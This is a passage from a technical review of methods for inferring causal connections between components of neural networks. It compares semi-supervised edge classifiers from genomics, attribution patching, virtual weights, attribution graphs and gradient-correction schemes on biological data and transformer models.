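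Hill and colleagues ran their largest test on yeast data. In each of 1,479 experiments, biologists had deleted one gene and measured the activity of 6,170 genes. The data also included 153 samples from unaltered yeast. Hill and colleagues chose 50 of the deleted genes at a time and labelled a pair "edge" if deleting gene *i* moved gene *j*'s activity more than five interquartile ranges from its normal median. That is nearly seven standard deviations if the gene's activity is normally distributed, so only very large effects count as edges. They required at least 2.5% of the 2,500 pairs to be edges and averaged the results over 25 repeats.

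The program built its scatter plots without any of the measurements used to define the labels. It used 76 unaltered samples and 124, 424 or 924 samples in which biologists had deleted a gene outside the chosen 50. The other 77 unaltered samples served only to define the labels.

In the first version of the test, Hill and colleagues hid the labels of randomly chosen pairs. MRCL compared well with the other methods in all twelve combinations of sample size and share of known labels that they tried. The researchers acknowledge that MRCL had information from known labels, which most of the other methods, including correlation and sparse regression, don't use.

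Hiding random pairs leaves the learner with many clues. If it knows that deleting gene *i* changed twenty other genes, it can guess that *i* also affects a twenty-first. The histograms can carry this information, because every scatter plot that involves *i* shows how *i* itself varies. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they hid whole rows of the table of labels, so the learner had to predict a deletion's effects without seeing any of them. They chose sets in which at least half of the genes affected another, so that there were effects to predict. MRCL again did better than the other methods, although k-nearest neighbours, a much simpler classifier, also did well. It gives an untested pair the majority label of the most similar tested pairs. In another comparison on hidden rows, MRCL appeared to outperform GIES, an algorithm that infers a graph from experimental data,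 even though GIES received the full measurements from the known deletions.

The first version resembles the task when the label is a connection's effect on the network's output, because patching then labels scattered pairs one at a time. When the label is a total effect on a later component, each patching experiment labels a whole row, so only the hidden-row results are relevant.

The second dataset was smaller and gave mixed results. It measured 35 proteins at seven time points in four human cancer cell lines, under eight growth conditions. Biologists had used drugs to block certain proteins in four treatments. For each cell line, Hill and colleagues hid every result of the treatment that blocked the protein mTOR, trained on the other treatments, and predicted which proteins the hidden treatment would change. MRCL did particularly well in two cell lines (BT549 and MCF7), was competitive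 in a third (UACC812) and did less well in the fourth (BT20). No method was best in all four. In BT549 and MCF7, MRCL was also competitive with the best entries in an open contest on the same data and with a statistical model designed for such data. But the test in each cell line covered only the effects of blocking mTOR on at most 35 proteins, so a few proteins could change the ranking of methods.

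The third dataset came from 820 breast tumours, in which researchers had measured the same 35 proteins without any intervention. The labels came from a graph of direct effects in the biochemical literature. Hill and colleagues hid a random part of this graph and predicted it from the rest, again with 25 repeats. MRCL performed well relative to the other methods, and its AUC rose as it received more labels or more tumours. Of the three tests, only this one used edges that stood for direct effects. It measured whether MRCL could complete the biologists' reference graph, which may differ from the direct effects in those tumours.

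### Learning from the tested pairs alone

It is unclear how much the untested pairs contributed to these results, because Hill and colleagues did not report a version of MRCL without the smoothness term. They gave this term little weight, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.001, and found that the results barely depended on either value. Their objective divides the term by m, but their formula for the solution divides it by m². If their program followed the formula, the smoothness term had almost no influence with 2,500 pairs, and MRCL was close to an ordinary supervised learner.

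Theory gives some reason to expect unlabelled data to help. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a conjecture that unlabelled examples can help when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. Other researchers have proved it for one class of models. An edge helps determine how its two components vary together, so here the label helps cause the features, and the conjecture allows untested pairs to help, though it does not show that they help much.

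Noè, Taschler and colleagues (2019), in *Ancestral causal learning in high dimensions with a human genome-wide application*, trained a standard classifier on only the tested pairs, then applied it to all the others. Their method, Scalable Causal Learning (SCL), uses the same histograms. The classifier is either a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero or a neural network with about 133,000 parameters.

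Noè and colleagues tested SCL on human nerve-tumour cells with about 19,000 genes. Biologists had suppressed 70 genes one at a time. The team used half of these experiments for training and test labels and the other half for the scatter plots. They labelled gene *j* as affected if its activity fell outside the range seen in 35 further experiments. They first removed every gene that half or more of the interventions affected, because a learner could have predicted "edge" for those genes without knowing anything about the sender. Tests on neural networks may need the same precaution, since a component that responds to almost any disturbance would inflate the apparent accuracy.

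The largest problem had about 665,000 pairs (35 interventions × 19,000 genes) and took roughly ten minutes on a workstation with 24 processor cores. Accuracy improved rapidly with the number of labels, both for random pairs and for interventions that the learner had never seen. Noè and colleagues also tried two kinds of flawed input that could arise with patching:

- **Wrong labels.** They relabelled some edges as non-edges and the same number of non-edges as edges. The regression remained accurate, and in large problems it could even restore many of the original labels. The neural network did much worse, probably because it was flexible enough to fit the errors. They suspect that a different design or stronger regularisation would solve this.
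- **Edges without non-edges.** They gave the learner a small number of known edges and treated every other pair as a non-edge. Accuracy again improved rapidly with the number of known edges. Published circuits provide information of this kind, because they usually list the connections that matter and leave the others out.

A later method from the same research group, Deep Discriminative Causal Learning (D2CL), replaces the compressed histogram with an image. *Deep Learning of Causal Structures in High Dimensions* (Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. A convolutional network, a type used to recognise objects in photographs, processes a smoothed version of the pair's scatter plot. A graph neural network processes the pair's neighbourhood in a rough initial graph built from correlations or a simple regression. Further layers combine the two results into a probability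 that *i* affects *j*.

Lagemann and colleagues tested D2CL on simulated systems with 1,500 variables and 1,024 samples. In some systems, a small neural network computed each variable from its causes. The table shows the AUC for four kinds of system at the lowest noise level in the study. Correlation and IDA use no labels. IDA estimates total effects from recorded data.

| How causes determine a variable | Type of effect | Correlation | IDA | SCL | D2CL |
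|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Direct | 0.718 | 0.748 | 0.641 | 0.789 |
| Linear function | Total | 0.553 | 0.907 | 0.708 | 0.928 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped function) | Direct | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped function) | Total | 0.511 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.947 |
| Small neural network with tanh | Direct | 0.691 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.686 |
| Small neural network with tanh | Total | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
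| Small neural network with leaky ReLU | Direct | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| Small neural network with leaky ReLU | Total | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.738 | 0.789 |

The rows with small neural networks are probably the most relevant to transformers. In these systems, D2CL was no better than plain correlation for direct effects, despite using labels and being much more complex. It was clearly better for total effects, with an AUC of 0.73 or 0.79 against about 0.55 for correlation, but patching already measures total effects easily. As the noise increased, D2CL's accuracy for direct effects fell more slowly than correlation's, but this matters less in a network whose activations contain no measurement noise.

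On real yeast data, Lagemann and colleagues tested D2CL only on deletions left out of training. It remained effective with all 5,535 available genes and the labels from 753 deletions. The image part degraded less than the graph part, both at this scale and when fewer deletions were available for training. Making 10% of the labels wrong reduced performance only moderately.

Lagemann and colleagues offer two assumptions, as intuition rather than theory, to explain why such a classifier can work. The first is that the functions linking causes to effects within a system resemble one another, so a classifier can apply what it learns from some pairs to others. This is plausible for a transformer, whose components share one architecture and one training process, but attention heads and MLPs compute different kinds of function and may need separate classifiers. The second assumption is that a large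 enough change in a single cause changes the effect. This fails for a component that responds only when two earlier components change together. The researchers also warn that a classifier trained on one system will not generally work on another, and that deep learning needs more examples than systems with few variables can provide.

### Learners that do not classify pairs

Some newer methods train on many simulated systems instead of on tested pairs from one real system. Researchers generate systems with known graphs, produce data from each, and train a model to predict each graph from its data. The central weakness of this approach, according to *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is that the model may do poorly on real data that differ from the simulations.

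The TICL method produces its training data from the system under study. It starts with a rough graph and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses one edge. After each change, it estimates how every variable depends on its causes and calculates how well the new graph fits the real data. It always accepts a change that improves the fit and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, and so collects a range of plausible graphs. It then generates artificial data from each graph and trains a classifier on these data, using the graph's known edges as the answers. The classifier predicts which variables have an edge between them and then works out the directions that the data can determine.

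Chen and colleagues found that TICL outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmark graphs. It needs no labelled edges, only data from normal operation and from interventions, and it can infer which variables an intervention changed. But it assumes there are no hidden common causes, and a graph of selected components usually leaves out some of their common causes. The published version also focuses on discrete variables, while activations are continuous.

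*MapPFN* (2026) predicts the results of whole interventions. From normal samples of a cell and the results of a few experiments in which biologists switched off a gene, it predicts the distribution of gene activity after switching off a different gene. It learned this from simulated cells and needs no further training for a new cell. The equivalent for a neural network would be to predict the row of an unpatched component, with the sizes of the effects as well as yes-or-no labels. The theoretical case for this approach assumes that the simulations include systems with the true causal graph. For transformers, somebody would first have to build a suitable collection of simulated networks or use small trained ones.

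Known effects can also serve as constraints instead of training examples. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) fits a linear model to recorded data and requires it to match known total effects, for instance that raising one variable raises another. On synthetic data, this worked better than requiring only that a path exist between the two variables. Such a method needs fewer labels than a classifier because each label restricts the model directly. But its predictions depend on a linear model, which may describe a transformer badly.

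Some of this literature uses "semi-supervised" differently. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery Under Latent Interventions* (Faria, Martins and Figueiredo, 2022), it means that researchers know which intervention produced some of the samples but not others. That problem does not arise with patching, because the researcher chooses the component to patch in every run.

Results on simulated data are a poor guide to real systems. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) describes a contest on real measurements from single cells. In early tests for the contest, methods that used interventions did no better than methods that didn't, and adding more interventions did not help. These methods infer a whole graph and do not train on labelled pairs, so the finding does not apply directly to MRCL. Still, a learner for neural networks needs testing on real networks, against a baseline that ignores the patches.

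### Features that are almost always zero

One advantage of using SAE features rather than attention heads in MRCL is that a feature's activation is a single number, which a scatter plot can show directly. A head's output is a vector, so the researcher would first have to reduce it to one number, such as its length, and could lose relevant information.

But most features are zero on most tokens, and the histograms cannot handle this. Take a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, always with a strength of 1. Its mean is 0.001 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so its active value is about 32 standard deviations above the mean, while the scatter plot stops at 3. Any feature with a single active strength exceeds this limit if it is active on fewer than a tenth of all tokens. The program either drops values beyond the limit or puts them all in the outermost squares, and either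 way it loses the differences in strength between them.

Two unconnected features that are each active on one token in a thousand will both be active on about one token in a million. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the size of the largest sample in the yeast test, each would be active about once, and they would almost never be active together. Nearly all pairs would then have almost the same histogram, with or without an edge. Since σ depends on the distance between neighbouring pairs, it would also shrink, and the scores would reflect chance differences of one or two tokens.

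The theory has the same problem. The proof that the histograms approach the true distribution assumes that this distribution has a smooth density, but a feature that is exactly zero on 99.9% of tokens has a spike at zero.

A better description would probably start with the tokens on which the sender is active. It could include how often the receiving feature is active on those tokens and on others, and how the two features' activation strengths vary together when both are active. It would also have to account for attention, which lets a feature at one token affect a feature at a later token. A scatter plot of values from the same token would not show this effect. Nobody has yet tested such descriptions in MRCL.

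### The cost of comparing a billion pairs

MRCL compares every pair with every other pair. With m pairs, the similarity matrix has m² entries, and the number of operations needed to solve the equations directly is proportional to m³. The table below assumes m³ operations, a trillion operations per second and eight bytes per entry.

| Pairs | Similarity matrix | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (50 yeast genes) | 50 megabytes | 0.02 seconds |
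| 32,000 (GPT-2 small) | 8 gigabytes | 33 seconds |
| 1.07 billion (two SAE dictionaries) | 9 exabytes | 39 million years |

The exact method is fast enough for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. For two dictionaries of features, it would take far longer than the 167 years needed to test every connection separately. Hill and colleagues mention that faster algorithms exist for large semi-supervised problems, but they did not try any.

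A supervised learner such as SCL avoids the matrix because it trains only on the tested pairs and then labels the others one by one. If Noè and colleagues' workstation processed a billion pairs at the speed it processed 665,000, it would need about eleven days, and several machines could share the work. That is much faster than testing every connection separately, but slower than measuring total effects by patching, which could be done in about 45 hours.

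A researcher could also keep the semi-supervised approach but use only a sample of the untested pairs. MRCL produces a function that can score any description, including those of pairs left out of the equations. With 1,000 tested and 20,000 untested pairs, solving the equations would take about ten seconds on the same assumptions. Scoring the remaining billion pairs would take less than an hour, not counting the time to compute their descriptions. Using a sample might preserve most of the benefit of unlabelled data, if there is one.

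The shortage of known edges would remain a problem. In the yeast test, at least 2.5% of pairs were edges, so 500 randomly labeled pairs would include about a dozen edges or more. For the 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, they would include about one.

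## What activations, gradients and weights reveal about an untested edge

If only one label in 500 is an edge, a learner depends heavily on how it describes each pair. MRCL describes a pair by its recorded values alone, because biologists rarely have anything else. In a neural network, a researcher can also read the weights connecting two components and compute gradients, which measure how much one number in the network changes when another changes slightly.

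### Predicting each component from earlier ones

CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, uses only activations. For each component *j*, it looks for coefficients Aᵢⱼ that predict the activation of *j* from those of earlier components. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (xⱼ − Σ Aᵢⱼ·xᵢ)² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the prediction fits, and its outer sum runs over the recorded inputs. The second term, called a lasso penalty, increases with the size of the coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. The pairs with nonzero coefficients are the edges.

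Regression alone cannot determine which of two related variables is the cause. CircuitLasso takes the direction from the order of computation and fixes at zero every coefficient that would lead from a later component to an earlier one. This also avoids a known problem with some causal discovery algorithms, which look accurate on simulated data only because effects there tend to vary more than their causes, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the right order.

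CircuitLasso describes these equations as a surrogate for the network's real computation. Reading the coefficients as causal effects would require assuming that the graph includes every common cause, that the unexplained part of each activation behaves like independent noise, and that all the relationships are linear. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a transformer. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so the unexplained part is the error from fitting linear equations to nonlinear functions, not random noise. The paper therefore uses the coefficients to decide which edges exist, not how strong they are.

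The evaluation compared the method with two gradient methods, EAP and EAP-ig, on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. Accuracy was measured by structural Hamming distance, the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones. The last two columns of the table leave out the IOI task and cover only the 16 synthetic ones.

| Method | Errors per task | Seconds per task | Missed edges (synthetic tasks) | Spurious edges (synthetic tasks) |
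|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| Empty graph | – | – | 3.31 | 0 |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. A version with nonlinear equations reduced errors to 2.84 per task but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

The last row, which is not part of the published comparison, shows the score for a method that finds no edges. The synthetic circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, so such a method would make 3.3 errors per task, compared with about 2.3 for CircuitLasso. Missed edges make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It found about 43% of the true edges, while EAP-ig found about half. About three quarters of the edges CircuitLasso reported were correct. The averages also imply that on the IOI task EAP made about 12 errors and the other two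 methods about 16 each, so the ranking of methods may depend on the kind of task.

With SAE features, the regression has much less data for each coefficient. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso predicted each feature from the 32,768 features of the previous layer, using per-sentence averages from 8,551 sentences. Because there are more coefficients than sentences, many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly, and the choice among them depends on the penalty. The CircuitLasso paper describes at least one of the resulting links as spurious.

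### What recorded activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that recorded activations generally do not determine what an intervention would do. A small case contains the idea of the proof. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every natural prompt, and the rest of the network computes

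F(x) = x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

On natural prompts the bracket is zero, so the output is x₂ for any c. But if a researcher raises x₁ by one and leaves x₂ alone, the output changes by c, which could be any positive or negative number. No correlation, regression or statistical test on the recorded data can reveal c, because the data are the same for every c. CircuitLasso likewise couldn't separate the effects of two earlier components whose activations always matched, because many ways of dividing a coefficient between them would give the same fit and the same penalty.

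The general proof replaces the two equal numbers with the set of directions in which the recorded activations differ. Guo and colleagues add to F a linear term that is constant along all these directions. The new function gives the same output on every recorded prompt, but responds differently to an intervention that moves the activation in any other direction. They can give the intervention any effect by changing the size of the added term.

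The proof treats F as unknown, but a researcher who has the weights can calculate F's gradient and so find c. The proof also requires an intervention that moves the activation outside the directions covered by the recorded data. Interventions almost always did so in Guo and colleagues' data, because they divided it into groups of at most eleven similar prompts. Eleven points differ from one another in at most ten directions, and an activation has hundreds or thousands. Thousands of varied prompts might cover every direction in a layer, in which case the proof would no longer apply, although effects along directions with very little variation would still be hard to estimate.

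Guo and colleagues also worked out why a regression goes wrong. Their probe is a linear regression of the network's output on a single feature. They compare the change that it implies, ρ, with the true effect of a small intervention, α, which they calculate from gradients. The gap has three parts:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

- **The Stein residual** is the difference between the slope across prompts and the slope at each prompt. Suppose the output is flat at a low level for half the prompts, flat at a high level for the other half, and steep only in between. The regression line slopes upwards, but a small change to any of the recorded activations has no effect.
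- **The omitted-variable term** arises when the feature varies together with something else that the intervention does not change. In the example with two equal numbers and c = 0, a regression on x₁ implies an effect of one, but the true effect is zero.
- **The edit–gradient covariance** matters for ablation, which sets a feature to zero and so changes it by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten, and the output depends on it (with a slope of 1) only on that prompt. The average effect of ablation is −1. Multiplying the average change (−1) by the average slope (0.1) gives −0.1, which is ten times too small.

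Guo and colleagues compared the effect calculated from gradients with the regression slope in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For a typical feature, the gradient effect was only 2.8–4.6% of the slope, so the regression overstated the effect by a factor of 20 to 35. When they ablated single features and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

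The probe did worse than a coin toss, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the probe predicted almost no effect. Almost none of these features were ever active on the last token. Probes that average over all tokens, as CircuitLasso does, avoided most of this problem but overstated the effects. The gradient also predicted the size of the change more accurately. Depending on the model, its average error was smaller than the probe's by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

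These results are compatible with CircuitLasso's benchmark scores. Guo and colleagues predicted the size and direction of a feature's effect on a pretrained model's output, whereas CircuitLasso only had to decide whether an edge exists between two components, in small transformers whose synthetic circuits have two to eight edges. The theorem shows that the data do not determine the answer, but a method can still guess well if its extra assumptions are correct. CircuitLasso assumes a known order and few edges, and both assumptions hold on the benchmark. The proof does not require F to be the network's final output, so the same uncertainty should apply to a later component's activation if it changes smoothly.

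### Gradients as approximate patches

To see how a gradient can stand in for a patch, let *a* be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch would make to it, and M the readout. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇M is the gradient of the readout with respect to *a*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only ∇M·δ. Two forward runs, one for each prompt, supply δ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Three passes therefore replace a separate run for each component.

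Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges. In their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of a connection is

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean)·∂M/∂e

Here *e* is the signal that the later component receives from the earlier one. EAP ranks all edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top-ranked ones. It scores all 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small with three passes per prompt pair. EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

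EAP's scores are much less accurate as estimates of individual effects. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patches in a small transformer on a task about completing Python documentation. The scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than using EAP alone.

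Some readouts make attribution patching useless. The readout used in ACDC measures how far the predictions have moved from their original values. Before any patch, this distance is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used readouts such as the logit difference.

Saturation is a more common problem. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and its score for the first is 6 higher than for the second. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives the first token 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. A patch that lowers the difference from 6 to −2 would reduce this share to 11.9%, a fall of 88 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient there predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points, and an important edge could easily be labeled "no edge".

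EAP-ig, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, reduces the problem by using gradients from several points along the way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as an extension of EAP that makes the resulting circuits more faithful to the network. In the attention example, averaging the gradients at five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 predicts a fall of 89 percentage points, and the midpoint gradient alone predicts 84. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found that estimates from midpoint gradients were close to the real effects of patches. Each additional point requires another backward pass.

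Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in gradient estimates of patching effects. They patched components in five model families and compared the real effects with the estimates for the five most important components in each test. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect on the IOI task but ranked 27th by gradient estimate, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

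Most of the error came from curvature in the layers after the patched component rather than in the component itself. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated, so a component's own activation function doesn't show whether its estimate can be trusted. Zhang and Wang calculate the second term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. Dividing its size by the size of the first term gives a reliability score. In Pythia-410M, scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although about two-thirds of the flagged estimates were not that wrong.

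Adding the second-derivative term to the estimate usually reduces the error, but it can overshoot when the patch is large. For Pythia-410M on the IOI task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the IOI task but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall, so some effects are hard to estimate even with second derivatives.

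All of these tests used effects on the network's output. Gradients save much less computation when the label is an effect on another component. One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number with respect to everything before it, so scoring every pair takes one pass for each receiver. Patching takes one run for each sender and gives the exact effects. Between two dictionaries of the same size, patching therefore needs no more runs than the gradient method needs passes. An SAE feature that is off also has a gradient of zero, even if a patch would switch it on. Using the feature's input before the threshold avoids this problem.

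### Weights and attribution graphs

The weights describe a connection without any prompt. Because the residual stream is a sum, the contribution of one feature to another has a simple form, which *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives for transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but predicts the output of an MLP from its input instead of rewriting one activation. Each of its features has an encoder direction, along which it reads the stream, and a decoder direction, along which it writes to it. If no normalisation or attention comes between them, an earlier feature *i* adds

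aᵢ·(dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the input of a later feature *j*. Here aᵢ is the activation of *i*, dᵢ is its decoder direction and eⱼ is the encoder direction of *j*. Only aᵢ depends on the prompt. The product Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ·eⱼ, known as a virtual weight, is fixed once training is over.

A virtual weight shows how strongly two features could interact, but not whether they do. Suppose the weight from feature *i* to feature *j* is 0.5 and *i* has an activation of 4, so *i* adds 2 to the input of *j*. If *j* switches on at 2.5 and other features add 1, removing *i* switches *j* off, but if the other features add 10, *j* stays on.

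Virtual weights can also be large by chance, because a model has many more features than dimensions. Two random unit vectors in the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M have a dot product of about 0.04 in size. But among 32,768 random directions, the largest dot product with a given feature will be nearly 0.2 in size. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) saw the effects of this interference when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them without ever affecting each other on real text.

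To filter out such pairs, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by a statistic from recorded activations:

TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E is the average over many tokens, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of *i*, with more weight on tokens where *j* is strongly active. If *i*'s activation is always 4 when *j* is active, a virtual weight of 0.5 gives a score of 2. If the two are never active together, the score is zero. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense when ranked by TWERA.

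The correction introduces its own errors. Some pairs with tiny virtual weights score high only because they are often active together, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result depends on the dataset that supplies the statistics. Inhibition is a worse problem because if *i* always switches *j* off, the two are never active together, and this real edge scores zero. A learner should therefore receive the virtual weight and the activation statistics as separate inputs, not only their product.

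Virtual weights also leave out signals that attention heads carry from one token to another. Attribution graphs include some of these signals, but each graph describes only one prompt. To build them, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLPs with these features and added error terms to make the activations match the original network on the chosen prompt. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and tokens. Each contribution becomes an edge.

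To estimate the influence of one feature on another through all routes, they ignore the signs of the edges and divide each feature's incoming edges by their total. If A is the resulting table of shares, the influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers routes with two steps, A³ covers routes with three, and I is the identity matrix. If one feature supplies half of the input to a second, which supplies 40% of the input to a third, this route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

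Ameisen and colleagues checked these values against interventions in an 18-layer language model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect averaged 0.72. This is unusually direct evidence for inferring edges, because the test measured effects between components rather than on the model's output. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a related test on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model.

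The predictions become less accurate with distance from the intervention. One layer after it, the changes in the original model and its replacement pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph normally includes only features active on the prompt, so it has no edges to features that a patch would switch on.

Another limitation is that attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why the model attended to a word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. The first "Aunt" probably guided attention to the earlier "Sally", but the graph has no edge for this role. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights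 were frozen, so the loss may often be small. But the graph can miss the most important edges for behaviours that depend on where the model attends.

Attribution graphs also require a lot of computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours for the nine-billion-parameter one. After that, each graph needs roughly one backward pass per active feature.

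### Correcting gradient scores with patches

For an effect on the output, the gradient score should be the learner's main input, since it comes closest to the quantity that a patch measures and costs very little. Written out for two features, the EAP score is a product of all three kinds of evidence:

score(*i* → *j*) = Δaᵢ · Vᵢⱼ · ∂M/∂uⱼ

Δaᵢ is the difference in the activation of *i* between the two prompts, Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight, and uⱼ is the input of *j* before its threshold. The formula leaves out attention and normalisation. If any factor is zero, so is the score. A zero Δaᵢ means that this prompt pair cannot test the edge, while a zero in the last factor may mean only that the output is saturated. A learner given the three factors separately, along with Zhang and Wang's reliability score, could treat these cases differently.

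Influence from an attribution graph is the best-tested input for predicting an effect on another component. Correlations and regression coefficients are weaker evidence for both kinds of label. They may still help where a gradient fails, because activations recorded on many prompts show how components vary over a wide range, while a gradient describes only behavior near one point.

Patch labels can then correct the gradient scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested this with Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Guided-AP calculates gradient scores for all the neurons in a layer, patches a small representative sample, and finds the error of each sampled score. It then adds the median error to the scores of the neurons outside the sample and uses the remaining patches to check the largest scores. For example, if an unpatched neuron has a score of 0.11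 and the median error in the sample is −0.02, its corrected score is 0.09, which is below an importance threshold of 0.10.

With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have up to 14,336 neurons, this correction reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest scores. The reduction was 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where the patches covered only 1% of the neurons. The sample had to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest scores, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine tests.

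Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. On factual recall, adding a head's average past error to its average gradient score reduced the overall error by 75–79%, although the patches covered only 13–18% of the heads. Using the patch results alone gave 6 to 15 times more error than this combination. But the correction raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the IOI task, probably because they had patched heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were large.

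These gains help less with completing a graph than they appear to. Within one prompt, all unpatched neurons receive the same correction, which can move a neuron across a threshold but cannot change their order from the most negative effect to the most positive. The correction therefore cannot be used to identify an unpatched neuron that matters more than another with a higher score. The corrections learned from earlier prompts differ between heads, but a head that no experiment has patched keeps its original score. Zhang and colleagues measured only effects on the output and did not test sparse features.

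A semi-supervised learner could predict the error in each untested edge's gradient score separately. Its training target would be the measured effect minus the gradient score, and its inputs could include the reliability score, the virtual weight and the types of the two components. For example, if gradient scores were consistently too low for edges that act through saturated attention, the learner could use patching results from a few of those edges to correct the scores of the others. Zhang and colleagues' general framework allows for such a model, but their experiments used only constant corrections.

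## What tested edges imply about others, and which to test next

MRCL and Guided-AP predict each untested case from similar cases. But edges also belong to a single graph, so results for some edges can limit the possibilities for others. Researchers in causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, have worked out many rules for making such inferences. Some of these rules deal with problems that don't arise in a neural network.

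### Directions and the order of layers

Suppose A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit this pattern: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. In the graph A → B ← C, where B is called a collider, A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known. For example, two dice rolls are independent, but once you know their sum, you can work out one roll from the other.

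The PC algorithm, a classic method of causal discovery, relies on this difference. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. Next, it directs arrows into the colliders it finds. Many of the other connections may still point either way, so, as Hill and colleagues note, the output is a class of equivalent graphs.

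Background knowledge, such as an experimental result, can reduce this class. If PC has found A – B – C without directions and an experiment shows that A affects B, the other arrow must run from B to C, because an arrow from C to B would have made B a collider, which PC would have detected. According to *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*, Meek worked out in 1995 how to find all the causal relations that the data and the background knowledge jointly imply.

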